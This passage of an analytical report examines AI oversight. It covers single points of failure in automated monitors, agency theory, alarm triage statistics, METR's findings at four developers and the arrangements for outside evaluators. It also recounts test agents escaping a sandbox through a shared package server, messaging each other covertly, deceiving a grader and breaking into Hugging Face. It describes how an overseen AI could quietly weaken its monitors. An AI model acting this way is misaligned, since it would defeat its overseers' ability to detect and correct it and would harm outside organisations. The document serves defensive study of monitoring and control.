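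The other side of the rule is also vulnerable, because the developer estimates p partly from the overseer's own reports and from logs that other models have summarised. The developer may lack an independent source to check these against, such as the bishop a Merovingian king could ask if he suspected his mayor of the palace.

A reversal can happen even if the monitor, unlike the Carolingians, who wanted the throne, has no aims at all. If it systematically misses one kind of attack, and nobody can recognise the omission or stop using the monitor, the developer has lost control of that part of its oversight. An overseer with its own aims is worse because it could try to bring this about, for instance by discouraging staff from keeping an alternative in working order.

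Models also lack much of what made the mayors strong. The Carolingians accumulated land and followers over several generations, whereas a model accumulates nothing unless the developer lets it keep notes, manage resources or help to train its successor. Developers can also keep a second monitor in reserve far more cheaply than a king could keep a second mayor. Most of a model's leverage would come from changes within the company, as reviewers lose practice and the company takes on work that it can't check any other way. Anthropic's code review is an early example. If the company switched off its automated reviewers, it would have to merge less code or merge more of it with little scrutiny. It could still do either, and the pauses of 2026 show that developers can stop some of their work when they are worried enough.

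### One switch for every overseer

Dependence also creates a single point of failure. Suppose a developer runs a monitor, a code reviewer and an auditor on its own machines, and all three obey any instruction that carries the right credentials. Someone who steals those credentials can switch all three off or, less noticeably, raise the score at which each one sends an alert. A manager under deadline pressure could do the same with a legitimate order.

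This can happen even without correlated errors. Three excellent overseers with nothing in common will still fail together if they share a switch. If each misses a given problem 10% of the time, independently of the others, and c is the chance that something has disabled them all, then

chance that all three fail = c + (1 − c) × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

The result is 0.1% when c is zero and 1.1%, eleven times as high, when c is 1%. Adding a fourth overseer of the same quality would lower the 1.1% only to 1.01%, while halving c would lower it to 0.6%. Once a developer has a few good overseers, it therefore gains more from protecting the switch than from adding another.

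The overseen system might also gain access to the switch. If its coding work includes the monitoring software, it helps maintain its own overseers, and a small change to a settings file could weaken all of them.

Requiring two people from different teams to approve any change to the overseers is a precaution that takes little effort. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of getting each person's credentials, c falls to 0.01% and the chance that all three overseers fail falls to about 0.11%. The two sets of credentials have to be separate, since an intruder who controls a system that issues both gets both. The precaution protects less against a bad order, because two managers may face the same deadline.

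The developer could also arrange for work to stop whenever an overseer stops sending a regular signal. An attacker might leave the signal on and change only the threshold, so the signal should depend on the overseer catching a planted violation every so often. However, an ordinary fault in the monitoring software will then halt everyone's work.

A third option is to place one overseer beyond the reach of the developer's ordinary commands, perhaps on machines that a separate organisation runs. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this moves the overseer from delegation to trusteeship. It removes the shared switch, but the developer can no longer quickly correct that overseer if it is wrong. A developer with several overseers can accept this for one of them because it can still retrain the rest.

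### Does agency theory apply to agents far more able than their principals?

The economist Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that the large literature on agency doesn't support the view that more able agents are harder to control. Agents who know or do things that others can't see may earn "agency rents", meaning more than it would take to hire them. But Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, which makes them infinitely smart, yet the losses in these models tend to be modest. If people delegate twice as much, he expects them to get about twice the benefit and lose about twice as much to agency problems.

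Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspects the child would do better. He puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

Hanson was answering Christiano, the alignment researcher who had helped propose iterated amplification. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become very good at whatever people can easily measure, while people gradually lose influence over where society is heading. Some systems might also come to seek influence for its own sake. In the passage Hanson quotes, people eventually reach a point where they "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", a danger that the shared switch also poses on a smaller scale.

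Christiano replied that his argument didn't need unusually large agency rents. Ordinary rents, earned on many tasks over a long time, could leave AI systems with most of the influence even if people were richer than before. This is closer to the story of the mayors than to a standard agency model. Nobody has to lose much on any single bargain for the agent to end up with the throne. Standard models usually end when the agent has finished the task and been paid. The political scientist Gehlbach describes work in progress with two colleagues on a model of dictators and their right-hand men. In that model the agent can try to become the principal, a feature he calls "peculiar".

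The best argument against Hanson is that economists usually assume the principal, like the agent, reasons perfectly. Such a principal knows everything the agent could do and would never accept an arrangement she expected to leave her worse off than doing without the agent, so the modest losses in the model partly follow from that assumption. But a developer could easily overlook something that a much more able system might do. Economists also tend to assume that courts will enforce the contract, and no court can enforce one against an agent that has become too powerful to punish.

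Hanson fairly answered part of this by noting that real principals overlook things all the time, so if oversights regularly caused disasters, researchers who study firms and governments should have noticed. He also pointed out that only certain kinds of private information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's own effort and ability, and that smarter agents needn't have much more of that kind of information. Christiano thought most economists would treat a gap in intelligence much like a gap in information, in which case a wider gap should cause larger losses.

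Advisers have deposed many child rulers, but they have also deposed many adults. These cases would count against Hanson only if children were deposed more often than adults in comparable circumstances, which a list of deposed children can't show. Hanson's analogy also leaves out competition. If a neighbouring kingdom acquires brilliant advisers, the child may have to follow advice that nobody at court understands, just to keep up. AI developers are in the same position whenever a rival automates its oversight first.

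*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that principal-agent theory extends to AI, including when one language model delegates to another. It also argues that recent terms for scheming, such as "deferred subversion", describe things that economists who design incentives had already defined. That may be right, but the economists' remedies may not work on a model that receives no pay.

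The literature can't rule out severe failures, because economists have rarely made the assumption that matters most, that the principal is less capable than the agent. But Hanson lists conditions that make agency harder however intelligent the agent is, including hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate easily. An AI overseer could meet all three if staff can't follow its work, the company has no substitute for it, and it checks a copy of itself. A developer can address each condition without first settling how dangerous intelligence is.

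### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Dependence makes oversight more stable as long as the developer can judge a random sample of the overseer's work. The developer then retrains the overseer to fix real faults, and each correction improves it. Without that ability, the developer can still retrain the overseer but has to guess what to correct. It may retrain the overseer for giving surprising verdicts, which would remove the good ones along with the bad.

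Reviewers can watch for this change by recording how often they can't tell whether a sampled verdict is right. If that share rises from 5% to 40%, the developer is losing real authority, even if the verdicts reviewers can judge look as good as ever. Agreement rates alone would not reveal the problem, because reviewers tend to accept verdicts they can't judge.

The developer must also be able to manage without the overseer for as long as replacing it takes. It can test this by switching the overseer off for a day and seeing how much work has to stop. The test disrupts little when a reserve monitor or enough trained staff can take over. If the developer is unwilling to run the test because too much work would stop, C in the rule above is already high, and the developer has little practical power to switch the overseer off.

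The same power to change an overseer works against oversight when the people who hold that power don't want to hear what the overseer reports. Dependence is therefore safer if the team under scrutiny can't change the overseer, and if no single person or set of credentials can change all the overseers at once. When the overseer's job is to inform the public about the developer, dependence does more harm than good in most respects. In that case, the terms of an evaluator's contract matter more than anyone's ability to retrain the evaluator.

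These safeguards get more expensive as systems improve. Reserve monitors, trained reviewers and trial shutdowns take money and time, and in a year without incidents they appear to achieve nothing. A developer under pressure from competitors will be tempted to let them lapse one at a time, and the overseer's formal position will look the same afterwards.

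## What the developer does with an alarm

A developer's power to switch off a system or an overseer matters only if somebody uses it when an alarm comes in. Some monitors can block an action themselves, but most of the ones developers described in 2026 alert a person, who then has to decide whether to stop the work.

### From monitor to decision

A monitor can raise alarms only about the activity it covers. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own agents. They estimated that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If the monitor caught 90% of the harmful actions in the traffic it covered, it would catch between 68% and 85% of harmful actions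 overall.

The calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally common in the traffic the monitor misses, which is doubtful. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than on research, and the attack came from a research test. The estimate describes the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, according to The Straits Times in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The company now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

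OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and rule out a false alarm within another 30, so the AI's work could continue for about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, agents needed just under 13 hours to get from a first foothold to administrative control of several groups of machines, so an hour's delay would have left time to limit the damage. An hour would be too long if the harm were the deletion of a database, so actions like that have to be checked before they run. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reads any action that needs special permissions before it runs, and either blocks it or asks the user. These checks also delay legitimate work, which is a reason to reserve them for the riskiest actions.

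Triage determines which alarms reach a person, and which person. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, so an alert's severity has to be judged before anyone has investigated it. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It found that such behaviour doesn't always fit the existing categories of safety or security incident. An agent that leaves notes on a shared server may not look serious to a security team looking for an intruder or to an alignment team looking for a model with bad aims.

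Finally, somebody needs the authority to stop the work. At OpenAI, the people who answer a page can now end the experiment. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers within a short time. Its new response plan also covers who may approve a restart. That decision deserves as much care as the decision to stop, because restarting after an incomplete repair exposes the company to the same problem again.

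### Nine real alarms in ten thousand

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the monitor is good. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then

chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

If each alarm takes five minutes to read, staff would need 834 hours a day to read them all, the full working day of more than 100 people. A second stage of review therefore has to discard nearly all the false alarms without discarding many real ones. The table shows what happens if each later stage passes on 90% of the real alarms it receives and 1% of the false ones, and if the second stage is worse at recognising false alarms.

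| Alarms that remain | Total per day | Real | Chance that one is real | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% | 834 hours |
| After a good second stage | 108 | 8.1 | 7.5% | 9 hours |
| After a good third stage | 8 | 7.3 | 88% | 40 minutes |
| After a second stage that passes on 20% of false alarms | 2,008 | 8.1 | 0.4% | 167 hours |

The last row shows what a developer might get if the second stage were a similar model reading the same material. The second model would often be suspicious of the same things as the first. The second stage needs different evidence, such as the whole session or the instructions the agent received.

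How good the second stage has to be depends on what staff do with the alarms it passes on. If a harmful action that nobody stops is 100 times as bad as a pause, pausing is worthwhile once an alarm is at least 1% likely to be real. The monitor's own alarms are far less likely than that to be real, and to bring them up to 1%, the second stage must be about 11 times as likely to pass on a real alarm as a false one. The good second stage in the table is 90 times as likely to, and the poor one only 4.5 times. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt is therefore worthwhile only after review that meets this standard.

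The developer could instead make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% but the monitor caught only 60% of harmful actions, staff would have about 1,000 alarms a day to read, and four of the ten harmful actions would raise no alarm.

Grouping the alarms by session can work better. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and all ten harmful ones are in the same session. An ordinary session produces one false alarm on average, and only about one in 290 produces five or more. If staff read only the sessions with at least five alarms, they would have about 35 to read, almost certainly including the harmful one. But false alarms don't fall at random, since an unusual but legitimate job can set off dozens. Grouping also helps less when many agents each do a small part of the harm.

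A reviewer who dismissed every first-stage alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, so a developer can't judge reviewers by how often they are right. It has to count how many real or planted violations they let through. The Anthropic staff who wrongly dismissed monitors' flags as false positives may have been following a habit that was usually right. Reviewing alarms would be harder still if the AI system behaved better. With one harmful action a day instead of ten, an alarm that passed the good second stage would be only 0.8% likely to be real, and under the costs above staff should ignore it.

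### What METR found at four developers

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

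METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These limits are reassuring only if the company investigates and makes the shutdown a priority, and it will do neither until someone takes an alarm seriously.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most capable models still depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read that reasoning were likely to work. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so the summary doesn't show whose monitoring was weak.

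METR also found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Real alarms may therefore be much more common than ten in a million, but most of them concern an agent cheating at its work. A reviewer who sees such cheating every week could easily mistake the start of something worse for another example of it.

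METR lists a second exercise, for August to October 2026, which probably resulted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That report covers only Anthropic and is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, so it doesn't update the findings on monitoring. It is relevant to the reviewers' workload, because review has to keep up with the pace of development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

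### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they used a shared server for software packages to leave each other messages and found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the test.

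The staff had several chances to stop this, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
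| 5 July | After the shared server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the known weaknesses and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity, and the investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

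The monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly identified where the activity came from but misjudged what it meant. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm about it looks like a false one. Whatever the company's formal chain of command, the people on call could in practice decide whether the test continued.

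The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it addressed the server's weaknesses, not the agents' behaviour. Tests restarted two days later, and the next day agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or what it implied, although a team had seen it in May and responders had in June. If the same people had known about all three warnings, they would have had good reason to ask why the agents kept looking for a way out.

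Part of the answer was in records that nobody had read at the time. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, no model had ever produced a correct answer, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. The training had sometimes rewarded this probing. The models had also stated explicitly in their reasoning that they were trying to deceive the automated grader. A monitor reading that reasoning could have reported both the probing and the attempts at deception.

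OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it is judging its own repaired system with hindsight. The company already had two weeks' warning, and an extra page would have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test continue. The new expectation that staff pause when in doubt is probably the more important change.

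Stopping the models also took longer than deciding to stop them. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It ended training and internal use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. It is now building tools to find and halt every workload of a given type across the company.

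Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary of the findings by Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators set out to understand the models' behaviour, so the history of the alarms comes mainly from OpenAI. Its account is easier to believe because it is unflattering. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

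METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data for similar cases. A narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

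### Pauses, a shelved model and a withdrawn pledge

OpenAI stopped more than one test after the breach. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, and the company fixed these. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced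 the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By Thanksgiving, OpenAI had released models called Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Shelving one version may have delayed the company by only weeks, though that could have been enough time to correct the fault.

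Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had been producing these environments faster than staff could vet them. A pause like this stops the risky training and gives reviewers time to work through their backlog. But the backlog will return if the company resumes producing environments at the old rate with the same staff.

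In February 2026, well before these incidents, Anthropic withdrew a more general commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, but version 3 dropped it. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

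With a pledge like this, the developer decides how to respond before the alarm comes, when nobody yet has a release date to protect. Without it, managers have to weigh the alarm against falling behind, just when they can see most clearly what they would lose. The argument for withdrawing the pledge is that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. This argument is serious if the danger comes from the industry as a whole, but weaker if the danger is the developer's own agents breaking into other people's computers, because a pause prevents that harm whatever competitors do.

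Written thresholds raise a related problem, because somebody has to declare that a system has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and is quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised new safety measures and a report on how the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown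 Calls* (2026). An early-warning threshold is much less useful if people are still arguing about whether a system has crossed it months after it may have done so.

### Do developers act before anyone is hurt?

On a favourable reading of 2026, developers act on alarms and accept real losses. In the ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it paused work twice, for about 25 days in total, although each pause covered different work. It also gave up a planned release and the use of a research model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company by listing steps it has taken, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. Even thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic, accepts that these steps involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

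The less favourable reading is that developers act mainly after outsiders have suffered harm or found out about it. The Hugging Face chronology fits this well. Three internal warnings between late May and early July led to at most a two-day interruption and some repairs. OpenAI shut down the whole family of models within days of learning that its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic's pause in August also followed incidents in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems.

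The September pause is a harder case for the critics. By OpenAI's figure of 11 days, it began on 20 September, the day of the incident, which the company says it contained. But The Insider, a Russian news site, places the pause in late September, shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. On either date, the company was already under heavy scrutiny. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the favourable reading, because the reported reason was a result from internal tests.

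The record suggests that OpenAI became much quicker to stop work after July, and that it took harm to another company to bring about the change. The record can't show how long the change will last. It is also biased, because outsiders hear about an alarm when harm follows or when the company announces its response. They rarely hear about alarms that staff quietly heeded or ignored without consequence, so the developers' usual behaviour could be better or worse than these cases suggest.

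A developer could settle much of this by publishing figures on every alarm severe enough to page someone, including how long staff took to decide, how often they stopped the work, and how many alarms proved real. Such figures would have shown that the 27 June alarm was correct and that the work continued after it, two weeks before anyone outside the company had reason to ask.

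## Outside evaluators who need the developer's access, money or consent

A developer's own figures on its alarms would be easier to believe if an outsider had checked them. But an outside evaluator needs the developer to give it access, often runs its tests on computing power the developer supplies, and may need the developer's consent to publish. Any of these could lead the evaluator to write a milder report. AI evaluation is too new for anyone to know how large this effect is, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

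### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor measured the factory's pollution and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. For 233 of them, chosen at random, four things changed:

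1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
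4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. These auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust, they reported 93% of factories within the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Readings just under the limit were presumably less likely to attract attention than much lower ones.

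The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old system, roughly one in three of the passing readings that auditors reported was false, compared with about one in twelve under the new one (calculated from the averages). Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

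Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report, reduced it the most. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay does little without rechecks, because a factory can still bribe the auditor. Rechecks are a weak incentive if factories choose their auditors, because auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit.

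The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Limiting the length of a relationship is one of Tirole's remedies for collusion, but the three-year limit did little here while factories still chose and paid the next auditor.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluations are harder to recheck than pollution readings. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later with the same equipment, but no instrument measures whether an AI system would sabotage its successor.

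### Bond ratings and aircraft

Companies that issue bonds commonly pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, since companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion as the Gujarat experiment.

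The US Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US House transportation committee investigated and reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the regulator had in several cases failed to pass on important safety information. These employees had a legal duty to the public, but their salaries and careers depended on Boeing. The case illustrates the conflict of interest but doesn't measure its effect, because an investigation after a disaster can't show what government inspectors would have caught in their place.

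### What an AI evaluator needs from the developer

Outside evaluators first need access from the developer. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes its statement that to judge the model's risks reliably, it would need to run experiments on the final version and do further training itself. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its evidence included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This was much better access, but Anthropic still decided how much to give.

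Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, during development, and many risks depend on how a company monitors and uses a model internally. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it isn't neutral, but OpenAI's own account of the attack supports its point about timing.

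Money is a smaller problem for some evaluators than it was for Gujarat's auditors. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore pay its staff without a developer's help, but it still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

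Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish authority over an evaluation's design, such as what to test and how to score it, from authority over the resources it depends on, including computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can keep working without the provider's approval. The distinction is still useful for embedded evaluators, who may choose their own questions but have to answer them on the developer's machines.

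Future invitations depend on the developer as well. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions them, and that the developer controls the terms either way. An evaluator that cared only about its own interests would soften a harsh report if

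chance that the harsh report ends its access × value of that access > chance that someone exposes the softening × cost of exposure

Suppose a harsh report raises an evaluator's chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. If the access is worth 100 to the evaluator and being caught softening the report would do 200 in damage, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. The Gujarat reform stopped factories from punishing a harsh auditor by hiring another, and its rechecks made dishonest auditors more likely to be caught. In AI, a dishonest evaluator is unlikely to be caught if nobody else has seen the evidence.

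Real evaluators also care about being right, and METR's value depends largely on its reputation for honesty. METR was not trying to please Anthropic when it reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

A developer can get a mild report even if no evaluator softens its findings, because honest evaluators may judge the same system differently and the developer can invite the one it expects to be least alarmed. So far, developers don't seem to be choosing evaluators this way. OpenAI invited METR back after METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of all four organisations that OpenAI picked but criticises the terms it gave them.

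### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, cites the agency's October report that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said that the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

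METR set out its own conditions on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the agreement with METR. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares the three agreements whose terms the parties described in the most detail.

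| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier runs, and more if OpenAI agrees |
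| What the developer can remove from the report | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

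METR's terms are the broadest. Its team has Anthropic computers and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the company cannot veto publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes much narrower access than the employee-equivalent access Apollo had called necessary seven weeks earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because it would be technically difficult to provide. Apollo might reasonably prefer limited access to none. But if even a respected evaluator has to accept the developer's terms or get no access, that suggests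 evaluators have little bargaining power.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for its computing and must approve each member of the team. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or declined. It may not publish results about internal models, which is a serious gap. OpenAI was still training the main model behind the Hugging Face attack when the attack happened, so Transluce's public report could not include a warning about a model like it.

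Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. The committee could act on a warning that the public never sees. Sending the full report there is better than leaving it with the team whose work Transluce criticises, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

METR will make two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In one, it will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, with some freedom to decide what to investigate. In the other, it will check whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour, although the two sides had not settled the scope of this assessment when OpenAI announced the programme. Under the same programme, Goodfire,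 which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, whereas METR's is in effect mostly for the public.

Anthropic's evaluators differ in similar ways, and it sorts them into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. In October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous one.

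Anthropic also works with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. Reuters reports only that Anthropic's partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's announcement of the Accenture partnership as an example of an evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. If Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, it could lose much more than the evaluation fee by publishing a harsh report. The bond ratings suggest that this larger stake is a greater concern than the fee.

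### Redaction in practice

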